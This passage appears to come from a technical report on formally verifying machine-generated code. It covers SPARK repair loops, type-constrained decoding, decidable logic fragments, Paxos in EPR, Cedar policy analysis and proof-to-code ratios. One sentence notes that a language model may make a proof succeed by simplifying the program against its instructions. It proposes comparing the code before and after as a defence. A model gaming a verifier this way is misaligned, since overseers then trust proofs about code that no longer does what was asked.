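The compiler enforces the ownership rules before a program runs, so they don't slow it down. Index tests and workarounds such as the extra table lookup do take time during the run, but the slowdown can be small. In 2025, Prossimo, which funds memory-safe replacements for C software, reported that the Rust video decoder rav1d was about 5% slower than the C program it was ported from. Both decoders use the same hand-written assembly code for much of the heaviest work, so the slowdown could be larger for a program written entirely in Rust.

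Jia and colleagues report no performance penalty for Rex, but they compare it with the kernel's existing extensions, which are also subject to safety restrictions. Their result therefore gives little evidence about the cost relative to unrestricted C. In SPARK, proof can recover some speed, because the compiler can omit the runtime range check once the verifier has proved that an index is always in range.

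### Keeping a language model inside the subset

The simplest way to keep a language model within a subset is to describe the rules in its instructions, run the checker on its output and return any error messages so it can try again. Cramer and McIntyre (2025) tested such a loop in *Verifying LLM-Generated Code in the Context of Software Verification with Ada/SPARK*. They removed annotations from 16 existing SPARK programs in various ways and asked GPT-4o to restore enough of them for the proof to succeed. Each retry included the failed attempt and the prover's messages. The system succeeded in 50.7% of the benchmark cases, though GPT-4o is now several generations old.

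GPT-4o was instructed not to change what the programs did, but a model can fail to follow instructions and make a proof succeed by simplifying the program. A gate should therefore compare the executable code before and after each attempt.

Type-constrained decoding enforces rules while the model writes. Language models produce text in small pieces called tokens. After the model proposes a token, a checker tests whether the unfinished program can still be completed into a well-typed one. If it can't, the system discards the token and draws another.

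*Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a partly written TypeScript program that ends in `parseInt(num`, where `num` is a number but `parseInt` requires text. An ordinary grammar check would allow a comma next, followed by a second argument. The type-constrained system searches for operations that turn a number into text, finds `.toString()` and blocks the comma.

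Mündler and colleagues tested six open-weight models with 2 to 34 billion parameters on TypeScript versions of two sets of short programming problems, HumanEval and MBPP. When the models wrote programs from descriptions, type constraints reduced compilation errors by 74.8% on HumanEval and 56.0% on MBPP. Enforcing only the grammar, even perfectly, would have reduced them by just 9.0% and 4.8%. The share of programs that passed their tests rose by an average of 3.5% in relative terms. Generation took 39% longer on HumanEval and 52% longer on MBPP, though a more efficient implementation could reduce the slowdown.

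These results depend on how the experiment handled the checker's incomplete support for TypeScript. The researchers first let each model write without constraints and kept the program if it compiled. They used constrained decoding only after a failure, so a false rejection by the checker could not affect a program that already compiled.

Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, tested the same checker and models with the constraints on from the start. In nearly every setting, the unconstrained models produced more programs that passed the tests than the constrained models did. The table gives the percentage of HumanEval programs that passed in each experiment. The unconstrained results differ because the experiments used different settings. The 2026 figures are for the least random sampling.

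| Model | 2025: unconstrained | 2025: constrained after a failure | 2026: unconstrained | 2026: constrained throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 29.1 | 30.2 | 35.7 | 32.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 56.6 | 58.3 | 58.4 | 50.5 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 69.5 | 71.2 | 70.4 | 67.6 |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 68.9 | 71.1 | 74.8 | 68.0 |
| CodeLlama 34B | 41.0 | 43.4 | 50.3 | 46.5 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 79.6 | 81.8 | 82.3 | 72.3 |

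False rejections explain much of the difference. Without constraints, the smallest model produced 4,231 HumanEval programs that compiled, and the checker rejected 982 of them, a false-rejection rate of about 23%. In one of these programs, the model called a function `isPalindrome` and defined it further down, which TypeScript allows but the checker doesn't support. Under constraints, the system blocked the name after `is`, and the model completed it as `isNaN`, an existing function that tests for something else. The resulting program was well typed but wrong. In other cases, the model repeated itself until it ran out of time or tokens.

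A repair loop handles this situation better because the model receives the complete program and can move the definition above the call. Constrained decoding can't change tokens it has already generated.

Training a model to write programs that the checker accepts narrows the gap between its constrained and unconstrained scores. Biagiola and colleagues rewarded two models for accepted programs. Qwen2.5's constrained score on HumanEval rose from 72.3% to 77.6%, compared with 82.0% for the trained model without constraints. The smallest model's two scores became almost equal, but mainly because its unconstrained score fell. The researchers trained and tested the models on problems from the same benchmarks, so the improvement may be smaller on new problems.

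They also tried a checker that accepted every valid program. For TOML, a simple format for configuration files, a complete grammar check raised the smallest model's share of exactly correct files from 31.3% to 48.1%. A newer model with 80 billion parameters scored 62.5% with or without the check, since it made almost no grammar mistakes.

The researchers then forbade the optional space before an equals sign, which still leaves every configuration expressible. The larger model's score dropped to 1.9%, whereas banning comments or a shorthand for nested keys did no harm. Anyone choosing a language subset for a model should therefore count how often the model uses each feature before banning it. If the model uses a feature often, it is safer to let it write freely, correct the code automatically where possible and use constrained decoding only when the complete program fails.

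## Restricting the logic to questions a solver can always decide

A program can stay inside a verifiable subset such as SPARK and still fail the check because the verifier's solver doesn't finish. The verifier turns the code and its annotations into proof obligations and passes each one to an SMT solver, a program that looks for values that satisfy a logical formula. The verifier uses the solver to look for values that make the obligation false. Any it finds are a counterexample, and if none exist, the obligation is true. But the solver may also reach its time limit or return "unknown", and the gate must then reject the program even if the obligation is true.

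Quantifiers ("for all" and "there exists") are a common cause. Suppose an annotation states that every task has a successor with a higher number. The solver applies this fact to particular tasks. Applying it to task a produces a successor s(a), which is also a task, so the solver can apply the fact again to get s(s(a)), and so on without end.

A decidable fragment is a class of formulas for which an algorithm always ends with a correct yes or no. If every obligation lies in such a fragment, the solver always reaches an answer, given enough time. A correct program can still fail verification if its annotations are too weak to prove the property, but the solver then returns a counterexample that the author can use to improve them. Rice's theorem implies that for some correct programs, no annotations in the fragment are strong enough.

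### Linear integer arithmetic

Linear integer arithmetic, also called Presburger arithmetic, allows addition, comparison and multiplication by constants, but not the product of two variables. Many array-bounds checks need nothing more, but image processing often does. Suppose a program stores an image of h rows and w columns in one array, with the pixel in row r and column c at index r × w + c. The verifier must prove that

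r × w + c < h × w, if 0 ≤ r < h and 0 ≤ c < w.

This is true because r is at most h − 1, so the left side is at most (h − 1) × w + c, which is less than h × w. But the formula multiplies variables, so it falls outside the fragment. A solver may still prove it, though no algorithm can decide every formula with products of integer variables. If all images are 640 pixels wide, the condition becomes 640r + c < 640h, which is linear. The check is then decidable, but the routine works only for that width.

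A decidable question can still take too long to answer. *Subclasses of Presburger Arithmetic and the Weak EXP Hierarchy* (2014) gives a doubly exponential time bound for the full theory, in which quantifiers can alternate freely. One such function, 2^(2ⁿ), grows from about 4 billion at n = 5 to about 18 billion billion at n = 6. Practical tools therefore mostly use formulas without quantifiers. The known algorithms for these still take exponential time in the worst case, but solvers usually handle ordinary bounds checks quickly.

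### The array property fragment

Specifications for arrays usually need "for all", as in "every element is at most m". *The Calculus of Computation* (Bradley and Manna, 2007) describes a fragment that allows such statements if they have the form "for all i, if F(i) then G(i)", where F restricts the positions and G describes the values stored there.

For arrays indexed by integers, F may use = or ≤ to compare i with another "for all" index or with a linear expression that contains no "for all" index, such as n − 1. In G, i may appear only as the whole index of a read, as in `a[i]`.

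| Property | In the fragment? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| For all i from 0 to n − 1, `a[i]` ≤ m | Yes | i is compared only with 0 and n − 1 |
| For all i ≤ j within the array, `a[i]` ≤ `a[j]` | Yes | Two "for all" indices may be compared using ≤ |
| For all i, `a[i]` ≤ `a[i+1]` | No | The read uses arithmetic on i |
| For all i, `a[b[i]]` = 0 | No | One read is inside another |
| For all i < j, `a[i]` ≠ `a[j]` | No | Two "for all" indices may not be compared using < |

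An author can often express the same property in an allowed form. For example, the second and third rows both describe a sorted array. But the last row describes an array with no duplicates, and there is no general way to express that in the fragment.

These limits ensure that a finite number of substitutions is enough. In the earlier loop that finds the largest element of an array, no element from 0 to k − 1 exceeds m before a pass, and the program has just checked that `a[k]` ≤ m. To show that no element from 0 to k exceeds m, the verifier uses the solver to search for a position j in that range with `a[j]` > m. The decision procedure substitutes only the index terms already present, which are j, k, 0 and k − 1. Substituting j shows that `a[j]` ≤ m if j is at most k − 1. Otherwise j = k, and `a[k]` ≤ m too, so there is no counterexample. If the invariant contained `a[i+1]`, substituting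 k for i would introduce k + 1, substituting k + 1 would introduce k + 2, and so on.

With t index terms, a formula with q "for all" indices has up to t^q substitutions. Twenty terms give up to 400 substitutions with two indices but 160,000 with four, so formulas should use few indices.

### Effectively propositional logic

Effectively propositional logic, or EPR, is suited to describing networks, permissions and other relations between objects. In its basic form, each formula starts with any "there exists" quantifiers, followed by any "for all" quantifiers. The formula may use constants and relations but not function symbols, such as the successor function s.

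If a formula in this form can be true, it can be true in a small world. Each object that "there exists" introduces can be given a name, which makes it a constant. If the formula is then true in some world, it stays true when all objects that no constant names are deleted, because a statement that held for all the objects still holds for those that remain, and without functions, no expression can refer to a deleted object. A formula with three constants therefore needs at most three objects.

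The solver can then replace the "for all" variables with constants in every possible way. With constants a, b and c and two variables, there are 3² = 9 cases, from (a, a) to (c, c). The solver now only has to decide whether basic statements, such as "a is connected to b", can be assigned true or false so that every case holds.

Ten constants and five variables give 100,000 cases, and the worst-case time is exponential even on an idealised machine that always guesses correctly. One formula with many variables can therefore take longer to check than a long list of formulas with two or three variables each.

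A useful extension sorts objects into types, such as nodes and rounds. A function from type A to type B, or a statement that for every object of type A there exists one of type B, adds an arrow from A to B. The fragment allows such functions and statements as long as the arrows never form a cycle, because the solver can then build only finitely many terms.

### How Paxos fits into EPR

Paxos is a protocol that lets several computers, called nodes, agree on one value even if messages get lost or some nodes stop. In each numbered round, a leader asks the nodes to join. A node that joins reports its latest vote and promises to ignore earlier rounds. Once a majority has joined, the leader proposes the value from the latest reported vote, or any value if no votes were reported. If a majority votes for the proposal, it becomes the decision. The safety property is that nodes never decide on two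 different values.

In *Paxos Made EPR* (2017), Padon, Losa and colleagues proved this property for Paxos and five variants using Ivy, a verification tool that relies on the solver Z3. People supplied the invariants, and Ivy checked them.

The researchers first had to remove the counting of nodes. The proof needs only one fact about majorities, that any two of them share a node, so they introduced an abstract type, quorum, with a membership relation and the axiom that for any two quorums there exists a node in both. They also replaced round numbers with objects that have an order but no arithmetic.

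The model still had cycles. A leader can propose a value only after every node in some quorum has sent a message to join the round, reporting an earlier round and a value. This condition has the form "for every node there exists an earlier round", which added an arrow from nodes to rounds. The invariant also required that for certain rounds there exists a node that has joined a later round, which added arrows from rounds to nodes and from rounds to rounds.

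Derived relations removed these cycles. `joined_round(n, r)` records that node n has joined round r, without mentioning the vote it reported. `left_round(n, r)` records that n has joined some round after r. The tool generates the code that keeps both relations up to date. The leader's condition becomes "every node in the quorum has joined the round", which no longer contains "there exists".

The first attempt with both relations produced a counterexample in which a node had joined a round according to `joined_round` but had never sent the corresponding message, so the leader missed its earlier vote. This can't happen in the protocol, but the invariant didn't rule it out, and stating the missing fact directly would have restored a cycle. So the researchers made the leader look up the votes themselves rather than the reports of them, and used Ivy to prove that this didn't change the protocol's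 behaviour. After another failed attempt, they added two simple facts about the derived relations, and the proof succeeded.

The table compares the final models with the originals. Z3 never finished on the originals without limits, so the researchers had to restrict them to two values and a fixed number of rounds. Each entry gives the average of ten runs or the number of runs that reached the 300-second time limit.

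| Protocol | EPR model, any number of rounds | Original, 4 rounds | Original, 16 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paxos | 1.0 s | 2.5 s | 9 of 10 timed out |
| Multi-Paxos | 1.2 s | 1.8 s | 7 of 10 timed out |
| Vertical Paxos | 2.2 s | 47 s | 9 of 10 timed out |
| Fast Paxos | 4.7 s | 19 s | 10 of 10 timed out |
| Flexible Paxos | 1.0 s | 2.7 s | 9 of 10 timed out |
| Stoppable Paxos | 3.8 s | 10 of 10 timed out | 10 of 10 timed out |

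Most of the creative work was reusable because the variants needed the same derived relations and very similar rewrites. Stoppable Paxos was harder because its published rule for proposing commands led to formulas outside EPR. The researchers therefore changed the algorithm, replacing that rule with a more permissive one that they proved safe.

The abstraction also leaves some errors undetected. If an implementation counted five out of ten nodes as a majority, two "majorities" could have no node in common. The axiom would then be false, but the proof would still succeed because it assumes the axiom. The proof covers only the protocol's design, so a project that generates an implementation has to show separately that the code follows the design and counts majorities correctly.

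### Cedar, a policy language designed for analysis

Amazon Web Services designed the Cedar policy language around a decidable fragment of logic. A Cedar policy determines who may do what in an application. For example, it can allow only a list's owner to delete the list. Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues explain in *Cedar* (2024) that the language has no general loops, allows multiplication only by a constant and limits searches to sets and hierarchies of groups. A compiler translates policies into formulas that an SMT solver can always decide.

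Group membership is one example of how the compiler avoids quantifiers. A policy that requires team A to be in team B and team B to be in team A can never allow a request, because Cedar doesn't allow cycles in group membership. The solver would report a false alarm if the formula left out that rule, but stating it for all teams would take a quantifier, which might make the solver time out or answer "unknown". The compiler therefore states the rule only for the teams and other objects that the policy mentions, which Cutler and colleagues prove is enough.

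In their tests on three example applications, translating and solving took 75.1 milliseconds on average. Worst-case time is still exponential, because a policy can combine any number of yes-or-no conditions. Rego, a rival language based on the logic language Datalog, can express more. But the researchers expect a comparable analyser for Rego to be difficult to build, because no algorithm can decide whether any two Datalog programs are equivalent.

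AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* describes an error that this analysis catches. A developer splits a photo-sharing policy into three parts, one of which blocks access to private photos. The new policies look equivalent to the old one, but the tool reports that they allow less, because owners can no longer see their own private photos. AWS has proved in Lean that the translation is sound and complete, so the analysis has no false alarms.

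AWS also uses Cedar for checker-gated generation. An administrator describes in ordinary language what an AI agent may do, and a language model translates the description into Cedar. The service has been generally available since March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*. *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* explains that the system first checks that the policy refers to real tools and parameters, then looks for logical mistakes, such as requiring a customer to be in both the gold and the platinum tier. The results guide corrections. AWS reports a significant improvement in accuracy but gives no figures.

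These checks can't show that a policy matches the administrator's intention. If the model wrote a refund limit of $10,000 instead of $1,000, the policy would still be logically sound. *AutoCedar* (2026) addresses this by writing requirements as Cedar policies too. The compiler can then decide whether a generated policy allows only what the requirement allows and, if not, return a request as a counterexample. People still have to check that the requirement is right.

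Cedar can't express some useful rules because it evaluates each request separately. In 2026, AWS released Dogwood, an extended language whose rules can depend on an agent's earlier actions. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) reports that AWS made Dogwood a separate language because these rules can't use Cedar's analysis. Losing that analysis matters because such rules are easy to get wrong. For example, if a rule caps transfers at $5,000 by adding up completed transfers, three requests for $2,000 each that arrive together will all pass, because none has completed yet. A rule that adds up requests instead would block the third.

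### Invariants written by language models

Language models may reduce the need for a decidable fragment such as EPR by finding invariants for protocol models written in unrestricted logic. In *Synthesizing Inductive Invariants for Distributed Protocols via IC3 and Large Language Models*, Cao, Wei and colleagues (2026) object that EPR excludes common ways of modelling protocols and can distort a protocol's natural structure. Their system works on specifications in TLA+, a widely used language for describing concurrent systems, without restricting the logic.

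They first asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a complete invariant for a protocol in which nodes vote on whether to commit a transaction. The model received a counterexample after each failure, but all 44 of its attempts failed. Many of its clauses were correct, but it kept adding false ones. For example, it claimed that an abort signal implies that some node didn't vote yes, but a node can vote yes and then crash. The counterexamples didn't show which clause was wrong.

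The researchers' system instead gives the model one bad state at a time, prompts it for clauses that exclude that state, and checks each clause separately. For the same protocol, this took two calls to the model and 171 seconds. The system found invariants for all 29 protocols tested, including an industrial one that none of four earlier tools had solved.

During the search, the system considers only small instances with a fixed number of nodes, so the questions stay finite. The researchers then proved in TLAPS, a proof system for TLA+, that the invariants hold for any number of nodes. This approach avoids rewriting the protocol for EPR but needs a separate proof at the end. The researchers didn't test the same model on EPR versions of the protocols, so the study doesn't show which approach takes less work overall.

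### Where a decidable fragment suits generated code

A gate can check whether a formula belongs to one of these fragments by searching its text for products of variables, forbidden array indices or cycles between types before calling the solver. It can then report exactly which expression the generator needs to change, whereas a timeout gives almost no information. Solver run times may also be more predictable. In the Paxos experiments, the EPR run times varied little when the researchers changed the solver's random seed.

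Decidable fragments are well suited to access rules, protocol designs and simple array routines, especially if a generator will submit many versions, because the work of finding a suitable abstraction can then be reused. They are poorly suited to code that relies on products of variables, such as cryptography or matrix routines with variable dimensions, and to properties that depend on exact counts.

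If only a few obligations fall outside the fragment, a project can prove those separately. In the image example, an engineer or a model could prove the inequality once in a proof assistant. The verifier could then treat r × w and h × w as ordinary numbers and use the proved inequality to check each access. As with the facts declared to Astrée, the generator must not be allowed to add such inequalities without proof.

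## How much annotation and proof verified software has needed

Restricting the language or the logic makes annotations easier to check, but somebody still has to write them. The usual measure of this work is the proof-to-code ratio, which is the number of lines of proof and annotation divided by the number of lines of executable code. It ranges from below 1:1 for short routines to more than 20:1 for an operating-system kernel.

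### How a verifier uses a loop invariant

Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier that relies on the SMT solver Z3. Written in Dafny, the earlier example of finding the largest element of an array looks like this:

```dafny
method Max(a: array<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires a.Length > 0
  ensures forall i :: 0 <= i < a.Length ==> a[i] <= m
  ensures exists i :: 0 <= i < a.Length && a[i] == m
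{
  m := a[0];
  var k := 1;
  while k < a.Length
    invariant 1 <= k <= a.Length
    invariant forall i :: 0 <= i < k ==> a[i] <= m
    invariant exists i :: 0 <= i < k && a[i] == m
  {
    if a[k] > m { m := a[k]; }
    k := k + 1;
  }
}
```

The `requires` line is the precondition, and the `ensures` lines are the postconditions. Together they form the method's contract.

Simple statements are easy to turn into formulas. To prove that a condition holds after an assignment, the verifier replaces the variable in the condition with the assigned expression and proves that the result held before the assignment. For example, to prove that no element before position `k` exceeds `m` after `k := k + 1`, it proves that no element before position `k + 1` exceeded `m` beforehand. An `if` produces one case to prove for each branch. At a call to another method, Dafny proves that method's precondition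 and then assumes its postcondition without using its body, so it can check each method separately.

A loop can run any number of times, so the verifier can't follow it pass by pass. Instead, it forgets everything about the variables that the loop changes, except what the invariants state. Writing n for the array's length, the second invariant leads to three obligations:

1. Entry: the invariant holds before the first pass. At that point k is 1 and m is `a[0]`, so the verifier only has to prove that `a[0]` ≤ `a[0]`.
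2. Preservation: if k < n and no element before position k exceeds m, then after one pass no element before position k + 1 exceeds the new m. The new m is `a[k]` if that was larger, and otherwise the old m.
3. Exit: when the loop stops, k is at least n, and the first invariant limits it to n. The second invariant therefore covers the entire array, which proves the first postcondition.

Dafny also proves that every array read is in bounds and that the loop ends, because n − k falls on each pass.

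If the programmer leaves out the second invariant, the verifier can establish only that, after the loop, k equals n and m equals some element of the array. The array [3, 7] with m = 3 fits these facts but violates the first postcondition, so Dafny rejects the method. This is a false rejection, because the method would return 7 for that array. The proof succeeds once the invariant is restored.

Ignoring lines with only a brace, the method has six executable lines and six lines of annotation, a ratio of 1:1. If the contract counts as specification and only the invariants count as proof, the ratio of proof to code is 0.5:1.

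Faria, Trigo and colleagues (2026) collected 110 short Dafny programs for *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs*. The programs had 2,505 lines of code and 1,211 lines of annotation, or about 0.5 lines of annotation per line of code. That figure was about 0.2 for programs that check a condition, such as whether a number is prime, but 1.3 for mathematical ones, such as computing Fibonacci numbers. More than half of the programs also needed hints for the solver. In one test, the solver couldn't prove that 4 is a perfect square until the programmer added the assertion that 2 × 2 = 4.

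People often write more annotations than the verifier needs. The Dafny project's blog describes an experiment that removed the annotations guiding the proof, such as invariants and assertions, from 326 existing programs. Only 83 then failed to verify.

### Ratios for larger systems

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that has unrestricted access to the hardware. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, describe how they proved its C code correct in Isabelle, a proof assistant in which people write the steps of a proof and the computer checks them.

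The researchers proved a property called refinement, which means that the C code never does anything the abstract specification doesn't allow. They first defined which program states correspond to which specification states. They then proved that whenever the program takes a step from one of these states, the specification can take a step from the corresponding state to one that matches the program's new state. They assumed that the compiler, the assembly code and the hardware are correct.

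The researchers split the proof into two stages, with a more detailed specification in between. The first stage took eight person-years, and 80% of that effort went into invariants. Invariants take a lot of work because many of them concern the entire kernel. For example, if the kernel keeps its waiting tasks in a doubly linked list, they have to prove that no pointer operation anywhere in the kernel can damage the list.

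CompCert is a C compiler written and verified in Rocq. Its main theorem is that the compiled program behaves as the source program does. An early version left the parser and assembler unverified. It had 42,000 lines of Rocq, of which 14% were the compiler, 10% defined the programming languages involved and 76% were proof. Leroy (2011) reports in *Verifying a compiler* that the project had grown to 50,000 lines and taken four person-years.

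Later projects relied more on SMT solvers. In *Ironclad Apps*, Hawblitzel, Howell and colleagues (2014) used Dafny to verify a complete set of software, including a kernel, drivers, cryptographic libraries and four applications. IronFleet, also in Dafny, consists of a Paxos-based replication library and a key-value store. *Atmosphere* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a microkernel of the same name, written in Rust and verified with Verus. *Verus: A Practical Foundation for Systems Verification* covers several smaller systems, including a page table, a memory allocator and crash-safe storage.

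The table gives the figures for these projects. The Ironclad figures come from *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025), a post on the microkerneldude blog by Gernot Heiser, one of seL4's developers.

| Project | Property proved | Executable lines | Proof lines | Ratio | Person-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 (Isabelle) | The C code refines an abstract specification | 8,700 | 165,000, or 200,000 with libraries and generated proofs | 19:1 or 23:1 | 11, or 20 with tools and libraries |
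| CompCert (Rocq) | Compiled code behaves as its source does | About 5,900 | About 32,000 | 5.4:1 | About 3 |
| Ironclad (Dafny) | Functional correctness and security of complete applications | 7,000 | 33,000 | 4.8:1 | – |
| IronFleet (Dafny) | Both systems follow their specifications and eventually respond | 5,114 | 39,253 | 7.7:1 | 3.7, including code and method |
| Verus case studies | Differs by system | 6,100 | 31,000 | 5.1:1 | – |
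| Atmosphere (Verus) | The kernel refines a high-level specification | About 6,000 | About 20,000 | 3.3:1 | 1.5, or under 2.5 with unverified parts |

### Why the ratios differ

Some of the variation comes from how people count. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the seL4 kernel, describes all 200,000 lines of its proof as manually written, whereas Klein and colleagues' total includes generated proofs. The group also says the proof covers only 7,500 of the 8,700 lines of C. Depending on which figures one uses, the ratio of proof to code ranges from 19:1 to 27:1. Similarly, the Dafny blog gives 8:1 for CompCert, compared with 5.4:1 in the table.

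Effort figures also vary with what is counted. Kleppmann estimates that seL4's proof took half a person-day per line of code, based on all 20 person-years of work. Nine of those person-years went into tools and libraries that other projects can reuse, and the remaining 11 come to a little over a quarter of a person-day per line.

As with SPARK's assurance levels, a stronger property requires more proof for the same code. Heiser's example is a sorting function. If the specification requires only that the output be in order and have the right length, a function that always returns 0, 1, 2 and so on satisfies it. Also requiring every output element to occur in the input excludes that function but still allows [1, 0, 1] to be sorted into [0, 0, 1]. A complete specification must also require each number to appear equally often in both lists.

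IronFleet's developers proved both safety, meaning that the systems never give a wrong answer, and liveness, meaning that they eventually respond. The liveness proofs for the two protocols take up about 10,000 lines, a quarter of the total. The seL4 proofs have grown since 2009. According to Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Trustworthy Systems*, they exceeded 600,000 lines in all, while the kernel had about 10,000 lines of C. That is about 60 lines of proof for each line of C, though the proof total includes security properties and proofs about software that runs on top of the kernel.

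Automation can replace many lines of proof. In IronFleet, one lemma about every possible step of the replication library needed only a precondition and a postcondition, because Dafny checked all ten kinds of step automatically. But solvers time out when they have too many facts to combine, so the developers had to hide definitions from the solver except where a proof needed them.

The table doesn't isolate the benefit of automation, because the projects proved different properties. CompCert's manual proofs have a lower ratio than IronFleet's largely automated ones. Heiser compared systems by specification size and roughly estimated that automated tools need a fifth as much proof. The comparison included only six systems, and Heiser doesn't claim the estimate holds for others.

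Reuse reduces the effort needed for later work. IronFleet's developers spent a person-month on a library that converted the replication system's messages to bytes and back, but little of it would have been useful elsewhere. They then spent several more weeks writing a general version, and adding the parts specific to the replication system took two hours. Klein and colleagues expected that verifying another kernel with their existing tools and methods would take six person-years instead of 11.

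Several projects also kept their ratios down by avoiding concurrency. If a kernel operation can pause halfway, the proof must show that whatever runs during the pause leaves the data in a state from which the operation can continue. The verified version of seL4 therefore ran on one processor with interrupts mostly disabled. Mars Research, which developed Atmosphere, chose a single lock for the kernel to simplify verification. A project that needs several processors to run kernel code at once will probably need a higher ratio of proof to code.

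In small examples from *Verus* (2023), a resizable array needed 26 lines of specification and proof for 41 lines of code (0.6:1). A lock that several threads can share needed 280 lines for 145 lines of code (1.9:1).

Developers write most verified systems from scratch, in a style that suits the proof. Gordon and colleagues (2025) point out that this seems to improve the ratio but leaves open how well the tools work on existing software. This bias matters less for generated code, because a generator can write in a suitable style from the start.

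### Proof size grows faster than specification size

It would be convenient to estimate the size of a proof before starting it. Matichuk, Murray and colleagues (2015), in *Empirical study towards a leading indicator for cost of formal software verification*, looked for a way to do this in 15,018 lemmas, or intermediate theorems, from seL4 and two other Isabelle projects. They measured two quantities for each lemma:

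- Statement size is the number of different definitions that the lemma's statement depends on, directly or through other definitions.
- Proof size is the number of lines in the lemma's proof and in the proofs of all the lemmas it relies on.

Within each project, proof size grew roughly with the square of statement size. The relationship was usually much clearer when the researchers left out definitions that a statement mentions but its proof never uses. For the invariants of seL4's abstract specification, the fit after this adjustment had an R² of 0.937, where 1 is a perfect fit.

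Blanchette, Haslbeck and colleagues, in *Mining the Archive of Formal Proofs*, repeated the analysis on a public library of Isabelle proofs. For JinjaThreads, a formal model of a Java-like language, they fitted this curve, where x is the statement size after the same correction:

proof lines ≈ 0.12x² + 16.48x + 283

A statement of size 100 would need about 3,100 lines of proof, one of size 200 about 8,400 and one of size 400 about 26,000. Doubling the size roughly triples the proof in this range and comes closer to quadrupling it for larger statements, where the squared term dominates.

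The curve fitted to one project can't be used to predict another. For an algebra project in the same library, the fitted curve gives about 24,700 lines at size 100, eight times as many as for JinjaThreads. About half of the library's projects had either an R² below 0.5 or too few data points. The best fits were mainly in software verification, but even there the coefficient of x² ranged from 0.07 to 21.29. Lemmas in the same project also share much of their proof, so the 15,018 lemmas provide far fewer independent observations than their number suggests.

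*Provably Trustworthy Systems* combines this result with two others from seL4. The length of the C code is roughly proportional to the length of its specification, and effort is roughly proportional to lines of proof. Together, the three results suggest that effort grows with the square of specification size. The researchers call for more work before anyone relies on this relationship, partly because the studies measured specifications in different ways.

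If the pattern holds, the ratio of proof to code increases with the size of a system. Doubling the code would quadruple the proof, so a ratio of 5:1 would become 10:1. A trial on one small module could then greatly underestimate the proof effort needed for a complete product.

Dividing a system into modules should help for the same reason. If proof effort is proportional to the square of specification size, each of four equal modules needs one-sixteenth of the effort for the entire system, and all four together need a quarter. Heiser, who makes this argument, warns that it is oversimplified, because the modules' specifications usually add up to more than the original and somebody has to prove that the modules work together. He also considers seL4 too interconnected to divide. Still, a project that can choose its architecture has good reason to generate small modules with short contracts.

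### What the ratio leaves out

The length of a finished proof is only a rough guide to the effort behind it, even when people write it. Dividing the lines of proof in the table by person-years gives about 15,000 lines a year for seL4, 13,000 for Atmosphere and 11,000 for IronFleet, whose effort figure also includes writing the code. These rates are similar, but they don't account for a lot of work that adds no lines to the finished proof. During the first stage of seL4's proof, for example, the researchers made about 300 changes to the abstract specification and 200 to the more detailed one.

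When a machine writes a proof, the proof's length no longer measures human labour. These projects record human work, but Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 together wrote correct annotations for 98.2% of Faria and colleagues' 110 programs. Repeated repairs tended to leave unnecessary assertions, so the researchers added a step that deletes generated text if the program still verifies just as quickly without it. A high ratio for a machine-written proof may therefore mean only that nobody has removed the unnecessary text.

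Longer proofs can still cost money, because a gate has to check the proof again whenever the code changes. Storage is cheap, since 200,000 lines of text take up only about 10 megabytes. IronFleet's complete check took more than six hours when run sequentially, though its developers rarely waited more than eight minutes because they spread the work over many machines. Atmosphere's takes less than 20 seconds on a laptop. For a generator that needs dozens of attempts, this difference in checking time matters much more than the difference in proof-to-code ratios.

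Updating a proof when the code changes can also take a lot of work. Before the kernel was finished, seL4's developers added interrupts, page tables and address spaces, which changed about 12% of the existing Haskell prototype and added another 37%. Redoing the proof took 1.5 to 2 person-years, about a third of the time they had spent on verification until then.

The ratio also omits the effect on running speed. In some tests, IronFleet's replication library reached less than half the peak throughput of an unverified competitor. Its developers had to prove every optimisation correct, so they had time for fewer.

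For checker-gated generation, the length of the specification often matters more than the length of the proof, because people have to read the specification. seL4's abstract specification has 4,900 lines. The top-level specification of IronFleet's replication library has 85, although the proof also relies on stated assumptions about the network and the operating system.

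## Attaching certificates to recover safe programs that the Linux kernel rejects

In the previous section, the same teams wrote and checked the proofs. With proof-carrying code, the producer of a program proves that it is safe and attaches the proof as a certificate, and the consumer only checks the proof before running the program. Necula and Lee (1996) proposed this arrangement in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* for operating-system kernels that run untrusted code.

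### Finding a proof and checking it

The scheme has four steps:

1. Safety policy: the consumer publishes the rules a program must obey. For a packet filter, a small program that selects network packets, the policy might allow it to read the packet and no other memory.
2. Proof obligations: a tool goes through the program and generates a formula for every operation that could break a rule. If the filter reads byte i of a packet with n bytes, the formula states that 0 ≤ i < n whenever the program reaches that read.
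3. Proof: the producer proves the formulas, using any tools it likes, and attaches the proofs to the program.
4. Check: the consumer generates the obligations again from the program it received and checks that the attached proofs establish them.

Because the consumer derives the proof obligations from the code, a proof about some other program won't match them. According to IMDEA Software, a research institute, a standard implementation consists of a logic for the policy, a generator of proof obligations, a format for certificates and a proof checker. The consumer has to trust its own policy, obligation generator and checker, but not the producer's compiler or prover.

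Necula and Lee attached safety proofs to packet filters written in hand-tuned assembly language. Checking a proof took 1 to 3 milliseconds and had to be done only once, after which the filter ran without any safety tests. The filters were faster than ones that relied on three other methods, including a safe programming language. Lee (1996) reports that finding a proof took 5 to 10 seconds, thousands of times as long as checking it, and that the prover sometimes could not finish until the programmer supplied a fact about arithmetic. The prover stored these facts, so it eventually handled most practical filters without help.

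Checking a proof is fast because the checker reads each step once and confirms that the stated rule applies to the earlier steps it cites. The time grows roughly in proportion to the proof's length, as long as each rule is simple to apply. A prover has to choose the steps, and if ten were possible at every point, a 33-step proof would be one of 10³³ sequences. Real solvers avoid trying almost all of these, but no known method is fast on every formula.

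### What the eBPF verifier can and cannot track

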